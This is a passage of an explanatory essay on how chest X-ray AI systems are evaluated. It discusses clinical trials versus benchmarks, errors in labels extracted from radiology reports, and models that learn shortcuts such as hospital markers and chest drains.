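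One cause of the gap is that the software affects patients through doctors' decisions. In a letter to *Nature Medicine*, reported by the health-care news site HealthExec, Peter McCulloch of the University of Oxford and colleagues argue that nobody can assume those decisions will mirror an algorithm's recommendations, so researchers must test the algorithm's safety while it influences doctors. A radiologist may trust the software too much, or learn to ignore it if it raises too many alarms. Navarro-Ballester adds that finding more disease improves care only if it changes how doctors treat the patient.

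Two readers with the same accuracy can also make very different mistakes. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a system and a group of doctors who each detect 95% of cancers. In their example, 5% of cancers are a rare, aggressive type that needs immediate treatment. Out of 1,000 cancers, then, 50 are aggressive, and the system and the doctors each miss 50 cancers in total. The doctors have trained themselves to watch for the aggressive type, so they mostly miss slow-growing cancers. The system saw few aggressive cases in training, and its training did not penalize missing them more than other errors. It could miss 40 of the 50 aggressive cancers and only 10 others. A reader study would show equal performance, but more patients would die from the system's mistakes.

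A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Researchers assign patients or clinics at random to care with or without the system and compare patient outcomes. Oakden-Rayner writes that a trial leaves little or no implementation gap because it directly measures the effect of using the system.

Calls for evidence from practice have become more common as the number of systems has grown. Navarro-Ballester distinguishes technical validity (accuracy on a dataset), workflow validity (whether the tool fits into radiologists' work) and clinical validity (whether it changes treatment or improves outcomes), and says that most studies stop at accuracy. He admits that nobody has tested this framework empirically. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (2026), the AI researcher Frank Rudzicz complains that the field keeps substituting performance on benchmarks for performance in the workflow.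 He cites a count of 4,609 papers on large language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

Few of these researchers think trials are the only acceptable evidence for every system. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon say that high-risk systems in particular need randomised trials, but concede that "there is no path from here to there", since no regulator was seriously considering such a requirement when they wrote. In a thesis, Oakden-Rayner calls trials expensive, slow and commercially risky, and considers it implausible that researchers will run them on the scale needed.

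Software also changes faster than trials finish. Mahmud Omar says in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that a model has had four updates by the end of a randomised trial, and that only continuous automated evaluation can keep up. This is a serious problem for general-purpose models, whose developers replace them every few months. It is less serious for a chest X-ray classifier, because the manufacturer can keep one version on sale while a trial runs. Some of what researchers learn from a trial, such as how radiologists react to a false alarm, probably also applies to the next version. Continuous evaluation of a model's answers cannot show whether patients are better off.

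Trials also have the weakness that critics find in external tests. Futoma and colleagues note that a randomised trial's results may not hold outside its setting. A successful trial at well-staffed hospitals in one country is limited evidence about a small hospital in another.

The more practical proposals put the tests in order. McCulloch and colleagues consider it unethical to go straight to a large trial and want developers to work in phases, as drug companies do. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes matching the study design to the kind of tool. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose a stopgap in which specialists list the dangerous subgroups for each task and developers report accuracy on each one. Hospitals would then monitor the system's errors after deployment. Liu, Glocker and colleagues, in *The medical algorithmic audit*, propose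 a similar search for errors because ordinary testing may miss them entirely. Subgroup testing is cheap compared with a trial, but as Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon acknowledge, it cannot measure how doctors respond to the software.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute turns on questions that evidence can answer:

1. Do labels taken from radiology reports describe the images? If they often do not, a high score against them partly measures agreement with mistakes.
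2. Does the model detect the disease, or something that goes with it, such as a chest tube or a type of scanner?
3. Is the comparison with radiologists a fair one, when they read without the patient's history or earlier images?
4. How much accuracy do models lose at other hospitals? If the loss is small and predictable, the case for testing at every hospital is weaker.
5. Do general-purpose models, which developers train on a much wider range of material than one hospital's X-rays, escape these objections?
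6. Have radiologist-level test results predicted results in the clinic? If they usually have, there is less need for a trial of each new system.

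## Do labels taken from radiology reports describe the images?

At the speed of the radiologists in the CheXNeXt study, one radiologist would need more than 1,000 hours to label the NIH collection once by hand. The X-rays already had written reports, so the NIH and Stanford used software to extract labels from the reports instead. Researchers often use such labels for testing as well as for training, as Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*.

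### How software turns a report into labels

Consider an invented report on a patient in intensive care, whose report from the day before noted an enlarged heart:

> *Findings:* No focal consolidation or pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. Heart size unchanged. *Impression:* Small left effusion. Cannot exclude early pneumonia at the right base. Otherwise no change.

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the NIH collection, describes a method that would process this report in four steps.

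1. **Find the disease words.** Two text-mining tools match words in the Findings and Impression sections to entries in medical dictionaries. Here they find consolidation, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and pneumonia. "Heart size unchanged" contains no disease word.
2. **Remove what the radiologist ruled out.** Simple programs look for "no" within a few words of the disease, and can miss the last item in a long list. Wang and colleagues analysed the grammar of each sentence instead, so the "no" covers both consolidation and pneumothorax.
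3. **Remove what the radiologist doubted.** The method discards uncertain mentions, so the possible pneumonia does not count.
4. **Write a 0 or 1 for each finding.** Only pleural effusion gets a 1.

| Finding | What the report says | NIH label | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Absent | 0 | Absent |
| Pneumothorax | Absent | 0 | Absent |
| Pleural effusion | Present | 1 | Present |
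| Pneumonia | Possible | 0 | Unclear |
| Cardiomegaly | Not mentioned | 0 | Present |

Phrases like "cannot exclude" are especially hard to label. In *NegBio*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2017), who built the NIH tool for detecting negation and uncertainty, count such phrases as positive findings but concede that their rules miss them, producing false negatives. Stanford's CheXpert software labels them "uncertain", and developers must decide whether to convert that label to a 0 or a 1. Under the looser rule that Zech and colleagues used at Mount Sinai, "cannot exclude pneumonia" would count as pneumonia.

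A label can be wrong for two reasons. The software may misread the report, for example by missing the "no" and labelling consolidation as present. Or it may read the report correctly, but the report does not match the image, as with the enlarged heart. The mismatch is usually an omission, because the radiologist is writing for a doctor who already knows about the heart. Better software can reduce or remove misreadings but cannot recover a finding the radiologist never wrote down.

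### What the dataset builders checked

Radiologists spend much of a report ruling things out, so tools that extract labels from reports need to detect negation. Peng and colleagues ran a dictionary tool over a public collection of reports from Indiana. Without negation detection, 13.8% of the findings it extracted were correct, compared with 89.8% when they used NegBio to detect negation.

Labelling software still misreads some reports. Rafferty and colleagues reproduce a report from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, that the software labelled as pneumonia although the radiologist saw no consolidation to suggest it. *PromptRad* (2026) gives an example in which NegBio counted "R/O metastasis" as a positive finding, although "R/O" stands for "rule out".

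Wang and colleagues had no hand-made labels for the NIH images, so they tested their method on the Indiana reports, which people had already annotated. The method's PPV was 90% overall and its sensitivity 91%. For pneumonia the PPV was only 66%, and the software found just 40% of the masses the annotators recorded. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) compares the MIMIC-CXR labels with those a radiologist assigned by hand to 687 reports.

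These checks compare the software's labels with a person's reading of the same report. They can detect misreadings, but not findings that the report leaves out, such as an enlarged heart.

### Comparing the labels with the images

For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner reviewed 50 randomly chosen NIH images for each of the 14 findings, and 50 that the software had labelled as having no finding. He was the only reader. He judged the labels by two rules, because Wang and colleagues had not defined them. Under the permissive rule, a label was correct if the image could plausibly show the finding. The clinical rule was closer to what a radiologist would report in practice.

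| NIH label | PPV, permissive rule | PPV, clinical rule | PPV from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not given |
| No finding | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The last column comes from the Indiana reports, so the two sets of figures come from different hospitals as well as different methods. With 50 images per row, a PPV of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Even so, the gaps for atelectasis, cardiomegaly and nodule are too wide to be due to chance, and the permissive rule favoured the labels.

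Oakden-Rayner mainly blames incomplete reports. That fits the "no finding" row, where about a quarter of the images showed something even under the permissive rule. It fits the other rows less well, because an omission produces a wrong 0, not a wrong 1. Some of the wrong 1s are probably misreadings. Others may come from radiologists who knew the patient's history, or from disagreement about a faint shadow. He concedes that he lacked the clinical information and that the released images have so few shades of grey that he often could not see anything behind the heart.

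At least for pneumonia, ordinary disagreement between radiologists does not fully explain the mismatch between labels and images. Oakden-Rayner cites a comparison in which the CheXNet team scored the original labels against their own radiologists, treating the labeling software as another reader. The labels had an F1 of 0.288, while the radiologists scored between 0.35 and 0.44.

### Emphysema and the problem of shared errors

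The emphysema labels were the worst in the audit. Emphysema normally means lung disease in which the air sacs break down and the lungs over-expand. Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, which looks different. Of the images labelled emphysema that Oakden-Rayner reviewed, 86% showed air under the skin. The software had apparently matched the word without distinguishing its two meanings.

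A model can score very well on such labels. CheXNet reached an AUROC of 0.937 for emphysema, the highest of its 14 results, when Rajpurkar and colleagues tested it on held-out NIH images with report-derived labels. An invented example shows how this can happen. In a test set of 1,000 images, the software has labelled 100 as emphysema. In line with the audit, 86 of those show air under the skin and 14 show the lung disease. None of the other 900 shows either. Model A has learned to find air under the skin, and Model B has learned to find the lung disease.

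| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive calls among the 86 with air under the skin | 80 | 0 |
| Positive calls among the 14 with the lung disease | 2 | 13 |
| Positive calls among the other 900 | 18 | 7 |
| Sensitivity, marked against the labels | 82 / 100 = 82% | 13 / 100 = 13% |
| Sensitivity, marked against the lung disease | 2 / 14 = 14% | 13 / 14 = 93% |
| PPV, marked against the labels | 82 / 100 = 82% | 13 / 20 = 65% |
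| PPV, marked against the lung disease | 2 / 100 = 2% | 13 / 20 = 65% |

Model A is nearly useless for diagnosing emphysema, but it scores much higher when tested against the labels. Training on the same kind of label also makes a network more likely to behave like Model A, because most of the positive examples show air under the skin. The mistake then goes unnoticed in a held-out test, as Oakden-Rayner warned.

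Against specialists' labels, however, CheXNeXt's AUROC for emphysema was only 0.704, far below the radiologists' 0.911. The model and the test images both differed from those that produced the 0.937, so that figure is not directly comparable with 0.704. The test set probably also had few true cases, which would help explain the model's wide 95% interval of 0.567 to 0.833. If only 14% of the 50 or so test images labelled emphysema showed the lung disease, they contributed about seven cases.

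Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested instead that emphysema is hard for a network to recognise because it changes both lungs evenly, and noted that the label was rare in training. Both may have contributed, but the wrong labels seem at least as likely a cause. The group's relabelling could not have corrected them, because it never removed a positive label.

CheXNeXt's AUROCs on specialist labels were higher than CheXNet's on report-derived labels for nine of the 14 findings. The AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.851 for pneumonia and from 0.780 to 0.894 for nodule. The other five were lower, with the largest falls in emphysema, cardiomegaly (0.925 to 0.831) and hernia (0.916 to 0.851). The same caveats apply, but this is roughly the pattern to expect if some label errors are random and others are systematic. A model cannot learn to reproduce random errors, so random errors in the test labels lower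 its score.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated both situations in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. When the labels' errors were independent of the model's, the measured score was usually too low. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the labels mark all of them and 10% of the healthy patients as diseased, the labels show 190 cases. A perfect model would find only the 100 real cases, so its measured sensitivity would be 53%.

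Overlapping errors have the opposite effect. In another of their examples, 3,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the labels are 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and the model is truly 80% on both. The labels mark 3,400 patients as diseased, 2,700 correctly and 700 wrongly. If the model's errors overlap with the labels' errors as much as possible, it agrees with the labels on 2,400 of the 2,700 and all of the 700, for an apparent sensitivity of 91%. If the errors overlap as little as possible, the apparent sensitivity is 62%. (Chavoshi and colleagues print 81.6% as the upper figure, but that divides by the model's positive calls instead of the labelled positives.) A score against report-derived labels can therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

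### Misreading or mismatch?

In a study by Rafferty and colleagues, two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each set had 20 images labeled with each of five diseases and 20 labeled as having no finding. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one agreed with 35% of the labels and the other with 15%.

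When at least one radiologist rejected a label, Rafferty and colleagues checked the written report. The report supported the radiologist in 61 of 71 disputed cases in MIMIC-CXR and in 64 of 70 in CheXpert. (The MIMIC-CXR categories add up to 74, so at least one of those counts is slightly off.) When the report supported the radiologist, the software that extracted the label had misread the report.

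The audit has weaknesses. The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images. In MIMIC-CXR, agreement was lowest for "lung cancer", a label that Rafferty and colleagues had renamed from "lung lesion". A radiologist could easily reject "lung cancer" for an image that does show a lesion. The sampling also made omissions from the reports hard to find, because 100 of the 120 images in each set had a positive label and only the 20 with no finding could reveal an omission.

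Studies that start from the images find many more omissions. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) had one group of radiologists label 1,000 chest X-ray examinations from the images and another group label the same examinations from the reports, without using software. The radiologists who read the images found cardiomegaly in 121 patients, and those who read the reports found it in 37. Both groups found it in only about 13 of the same patients. The F1 score between the two sets of labels was 0.17 for cardiomegaly and 0.69 for the presence of any abnormality.

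Olatunji and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to findings that did not matter for the patient's immediate care. Radiologists left medical devices, unchanged findings and age-related spinal wear out of their reports. A few disagreements were errors by one side or the other. Consolidation, however, was labelled more often from the reports (257 cases) than from the images (143).

Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for *VisualCheXbert*. They compared the labels that a panel of radiologists gave the images in the CheXpert test set with the labels that another radiologist gave after reading only the reports. The average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain reports.

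The disagreements had recognisable causes. In 101 examinations the image showed an enlarged heart that the report did not mention, often because the patient was in intensive care, where radiologists do not keep repeating the finding. In 65 examinations the report mentioned pleural effusion but the panel saw none. Many of those reports described a small remnant of fluid that the radiologist knew about from earlier X-rays.

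Part of the low agreement comes from the study's design. The report reader saw only the Impression section, and some findings appear only in the Findings section. The reader also had instructions to mark the most specific finding and leave broader categories blank, which probably accounts for most of the 223 disagreements about "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a category that includes cardiomegaly.

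Jain and colleagues found that Stanford's software matched the image labels about as well as a radiologist reading the reports did. The software's average F1 was 0.54, and the radiologist's was between 0.47 and 0.56. For the common findings in this test, then, even a perfect reading of the reports would have improved agreement with the image labels only a little. This is compatible with the many misreadings that Rafferty and colleagues found, because they sampled equally from rare and common labels, while Jain and colleagues scored only findings with at least 50 positive images. When a finding is rare, a few misreadings can outnumber the true cases.

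A newer audit, in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem with the Impression section by comparing both sections of the reports with two radiologists' reviews of CheXpert images. The reports left out 14 of 32 enlarged hearts, 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis and 16 of 142 pleural effusions. These rates are probably too high, because a finding counted if either radiologist thought it was probably present.

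Labels can omit findings even when they aren't taken from report text. Oakden-Rayner also audited MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and hand X-rays that radiologists had marked normal or abnormal as they reported them. The radiologists' labels were abnormal for 92% of the fractures he found, but for only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. Many of the radiologists apparently took "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

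### Noisy training labels and clean test labels

Defenders of report-derived labels can reply that the labels only need to be good enough for training. A large network can learn from partly wrong labels if the errors are unrelated to the image. Suppose radiologists mention a random 60% of enlarged hearts, and the labeling software never labels a normal heart as enlarged. A network trained on those labels should output about 0.6 for a clearly enlarged heart and about 0 for a normal one. The ranking of the images, and therefore the AUROC, is still correct, although the threshold needs adjusting.

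The results partly support the view that labels taken from reports describe the images. Jain and colleagues trained one network on the report-derived labels from CheXpert and another on those from MIMIC-CXR. Measured against the panel's labels on the CheXpert test set, the networks had AUROCs of 0.875 and 0.883, respectively. CheXNeXt was trained on the flawed NIH labels, but it was not significantly worse than radiologists on 11 findings.

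Google used a more careful reference standard in its version of this approach. In *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, Steiner and Shetty (2019) describe models that detect pneumothorax, nodules and masses, fractures, and cloudy areas in the lung. A language-processing model extracted labels from the reports for more than 560,000 images from the Apollo Hospitals network. Radiologists also looked at about 37,000 Apollo and NIH images directly, to reduce the effect of extraction errors.

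Three radiologists read each tuning and test image and settled their disagreements through an anonymous online discussion to produce an adjudicated label. Discussion has an advantage over a majority vote because a radiologist who is the only one to notice a subtle finding at first can persuade the other two. Measured against these labels, the models performed at radiologist level on all four findings, on both the Apollo and the NIH images.

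Google released its adjudicated labels for 4,374 NIH images, about 4% of the collection. They cover only the four findings, so they cannot show what happened with emphysema or cardiomegaly. Like the CheXNeXt panel's labels, they are expert opinion, not confirmed diagnoses.

However, clean test labels do not fix a model trained on wrong ones. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but the emphysema error was systematic and trained the network to look for the wrong thing. Omissions can be systematic too. Kobayashi and colleagues compared images whose reports mentioned a finding with images whose reports omitted it. They could not statistically distinguish the two groups for atelectasis or pleural effusion. For cardiomegaly the groups differed, so the omissions were not random, and a network could learn which enlarged hearts radiologists tend not to mention.

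### Labels from large language models

Recent work replaces the hand-written rules with large language models, which handle negation and uncertainty much better. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) reports that GPT-4o extracted 98.6% of 61,488 labels correctly from reports on arm and hand X-rays. For *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026), a physician checked 500 sentences from chest CT reports and found that the extraction captured 97.9% of the stated findings. *More performant and scalable* (2025) found that an image model trained on language-model labels performed about as well as models trained on labels from more expensive methods.

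Newer label lists also separate the two meanings of emphysema. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes CheXGPT, a labeller whose 13 categories include subcutaneous emphysema, and extends the approach to 76 categories.

Rare findings are still a problem, for the same reason that PPV falls when a disease is rare. If a finding is present in 1.2% of reports, and a language model is right 98.6% of the time both when it is present and when it is absent, then only about 46% of the model's positive labels are correct. The published 98.6% is an average over all labels, so accuracy for a rare finding could be higher or lower.

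These methods correct misreadings of reports, but they can't recover a finding that a report omits, such as an enlarged heart, and the checks on them still compare labels with text. *Med-AR* (2026), which used language models to extract a wider range of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert reports, warns that its labels are weak evidence about the images because nobody has checked the labels against an independent reading.

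To deal with the mismatch between reports and images, Jain and colleagues trained a language model to predict, from a report's text, what an image classifier would detect in the X-ray. The resulting labels agreed with the image panel better than the radiologist reading the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1. More than half of the 0.12 gain came from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where the study's instructions had put the radiologist at a disadvantage. The method also passes on any mistakes the image classifier makes.

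Kobayashi and colleagues changed the training instead. They treat a finding that the report does not mention as unknown, not as absent. *CLEAR* (2025) gives a reason to keep those two apart, which is that radiologists often do not write down negative findings. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a model that writes reports, and the correction works as follows. Let α be the share of all images that truly show the finding, and let *L* be the average penalty the model receives on a group of images when it is trained to leave the finding out. Then:

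(1 − α) × *L*(images without the finding) = *L*(all images) − α × *L*(images with the finding)

Nobody knows which images belong to the group on the left, but both terms on the right can be estimated. The images for which a radiologist mentioned the finding are used to represent all images that show it. When the researchers deleted up to 30% of the mentions from the training reports, the corrected model's sensitivity stayed at about 0.76, while the uncorrected model's fell.

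The correction depends on a good estimate of α and on a similarity between cases where the report mentions a finding and cases where the report omits it. On real CheXpert omissions, it recovered more missed findings overall than uncorrected training, although Kobayashi and colleagues say the test set was too small to be certain of consistent gains. It did not help with cardiomegaly, the finding the reports in their audit omitted most often.

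## Does the model detect the disease or something that goes with it?

Even with perfect labels, a model could score well without detecting the disease. Training rewards a network for using any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it is a sign of disease. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that only goes with the disease in the training data. It might be a metal marker that only one hospital uses, or a tube that a doctor inserted after making the diagnosis. The overall score on held-out images from the same source does not reveal whether the model relies on a shortcut.

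### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues tested this with 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana University's network. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and measured each network's AUROC on images it had not been trained on.

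| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other network's hospital. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but with only 39 pneumonia cases there, the test could easily have missed a real drop. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but significantly lower at Indiana, at 0.815 (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885).

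The network scored 0.931 only when the researchers ranked both hospitals' images in one list. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the single-hospital networks. The more varied training data therefore did not make it better at picking out pneumonia within either hospital.

### What the hospital alone is worth

Zech and colleagues then tried a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked each image by how common pneumonia was at its hospital. On the pooled test set, the rule had an AUROC of 0.861. That figure follows roughly from the two prevalences and the sizes of the test sets:

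| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 8,388 | 22,062 | 30,450 |
| With pneumonia | 2,869 (34.2%) | 265 (1.2%) | 3,134 |
| Without pneumonia | 5,519 | 21,797 | 27,316 |

Mount Sinai has 91.5% of the pneumonia cases, and the NIH has 79.8% of the other images. The AUROC compares every pneumonia case with every image without pneumonia, and a tie counts as half. There are three kinds of pair:

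- The pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other image is from the NIH. This happens in 0.915 × 0.798 = 73.0% of pairs, and the rule ranks them correctly.
- Both images are from the same hospital. This happens in 25.3% of pairs, and the rule ties.
- The pneumonia case is from the NIH and the other image is from Mount Sinai. This happens in the remaining 1.7% of pairs, and the rule ranks them wrongly.

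The AUROC is therefore about 0.730 + 0.253 / 2 = 0.857. This is a little below 0.861, probably because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images (about 36%, judging by the study's accuracy figures) than in the whole collection.

The network ranked only 73% to 81% of same-hospital pairs correctly, so by the same arithmetic, it must have ranked at least 97% of the first kind of pair correctly to reach 0.931 overall.

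This doesn't yet prove that the network used the hospital as a cue. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Those patients' pneumonia may have been easier to see.

### Changing how common pneumonia was at each hospital

To separate these explanations, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out images with the same mix and on the Indiana images. The last column gives the result of the hospital-only rule for each mix, calculated as above.

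| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC | Hospital-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the internal and external scores were nearly equal. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose, whichever hospital had the higher rate. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai could explain a rise when most of the pneumonia was there, but not when most of it was at the NIH. The networks must have learned whichever link between hospital and disease the training data contained.

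The experiment shows more clearly that the imbalance inflated the internal score than that it made the network worse. At Indiana, the AUROC was 0.732 for the balanced network and 0.641 for the most unbalanced one, but the intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

### Recognising the hospital and using it

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right were a strong clue, but the network did not need them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

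Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The emergency department's machines had stored images with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and the researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Rafferty and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with four public collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, which comes from a Spanish hospital. Their classifier identified the source of 98.5% of test images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It was weakest on CheXpert, at 89.7%. They used only images taken with the X-ray beam passing from back to front, so the classifier could not have used beam direction to identify the source.

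These classifiers show that the images contain the cue, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it, because the researchers trained them specifically to recognise the source. A cue helps a network only if it is associated with the disease in the training data. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of ward patients and 32.8% of emergency patients had pneumonia, but most of the images came from the wards. By the same arithmetic as before, a rule based only on the department would have an AUROC of about 0.51, so the department was almost useless for ranking patients even though it was perfectly recognisable.

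If all the images come from one hospital, a model cannot use the hospital's identity to predict disease. Each of the Stanford reader studies drew its training and test images from a single institution, so hospital recognition cannot explain their scores, though cues that vary among one hospital's patients still could.

To show that a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue or its link with the disease. The training sets with different pneumonia rates changed the link. Researchers can also edit the cue in an image without changing the lungs, or test the model on patients who have the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue.

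### Chest drains and hidden stratification

The chest tubes, or drains, that doctors often insert to treat a pneumothorax are easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that reproduced CheXNet's training and results on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

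| | All pneumothoraces | With a chest drain | Without a chest drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| PPV | not given | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The group calls this hidden stratification, meaning that one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the average score hides poor performance on one of them. Here the hidden cases are the untreated pneumothoraces, which matter most because they can be fatal.

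The published numbers are not quite consistent. If the group scored both kinds of pneumothorax against the same disease-free images, the overall AUROC should be the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. With drains in 80% of cases, that average is 0.91. The reported 0.87 would require drains in about 60%. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, used drain labels from non-expert annotators, who found drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothoraces in the NIH's official test set, or 63%. By either figure, most of the pneumothorax cases had already been treated.

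A performance gap between images with and without drains is also only indirect evidence of a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the network to do better on images with drains partly because those images had more accurate labels. The size of the gap varies between models. Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and reports, and its AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

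Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested more directly whether a network detects pneumothorax or the drain used to treat it. They trained it on CheXpert images in which 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without it. The 100 test images included 25 of each combination of drain and disease. On the images with both or neither, the network had an AUROC of 0.995. On the images with only one of the two, its AUROC was 0.226, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When a patient with only a drain was compared with one with only a pneumothorax, the network gave the patient with the drain a higher score about 77% of the time.

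The result shows how strongly a standard network will rely on drains when they predict the label in the training data. The researchers built in that link on purpose, so the result does not measure how much any published model relied on drains.

Hidden stratification can also occur without a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues re-examined a network for hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a group of just 38 cases. To find such gaps, they suggest labelling the important subgroups in the test set, having a doctor look for patterns in the errors, or using software to group similar cases and compare their error rates. On the pneumothorax images, the software found a low-error group in which 84% of patients had drains and a high-error group in which only 17% did. On the MURA collection of arm and hand X-rays, it did not separate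 the subgroups usefully.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the dataset

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that many of these groups had taken all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Every difference between the collections, such as the style of the text markers, then matched the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers call this worst-case confounding.

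*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis by DeGrave (2024), gives the final results of tests on two datasets. Dataset I followed the common approach, combining 408 COVID-19 images, mainly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Dataset II took both kinds of image from one region of Spain, though still from separate collections. Networks trained on Dataset I had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II scored 0.995 on held-out images from Dataset II and 0.70 on Dataset I. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so on the other dataset the networks trained on Dataset I lost 47% of their advantage over guessing, and those trained on Dataset II lost 60%.

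The group checked other explanations for the drop. The drop persisted in ten network designs, including three that other researchers had built for COVID-19. It also persisted when the group counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so patients with normal-looking lungs were not the cause.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative image. The network's output for the negative image rose from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%, although the lungs were unchanged. The output for the COVID-19 image fell, but stayed above 98%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, also raised the output. Both edits had similar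 effects on a random sample of images.

This experiment comes closest to proving that a network uses a cue, because nothing else in the image changed. It also shows that the network relied on more than the cue, since the COVID-19 image still scored as positive without its own marker. The remaining evidence could have included both genuine signs of disease and other shortcuts.

Some shortcuts still work in an external test. In both datasets, COVID-19 was more common among the men than the women, and networks could identify a patient's sex from the X-ray almost perfectly. A network that used sex as a clue would therefore keep some of its accuracy on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues judge from several pieces of evidence that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, though they did not measure the share.

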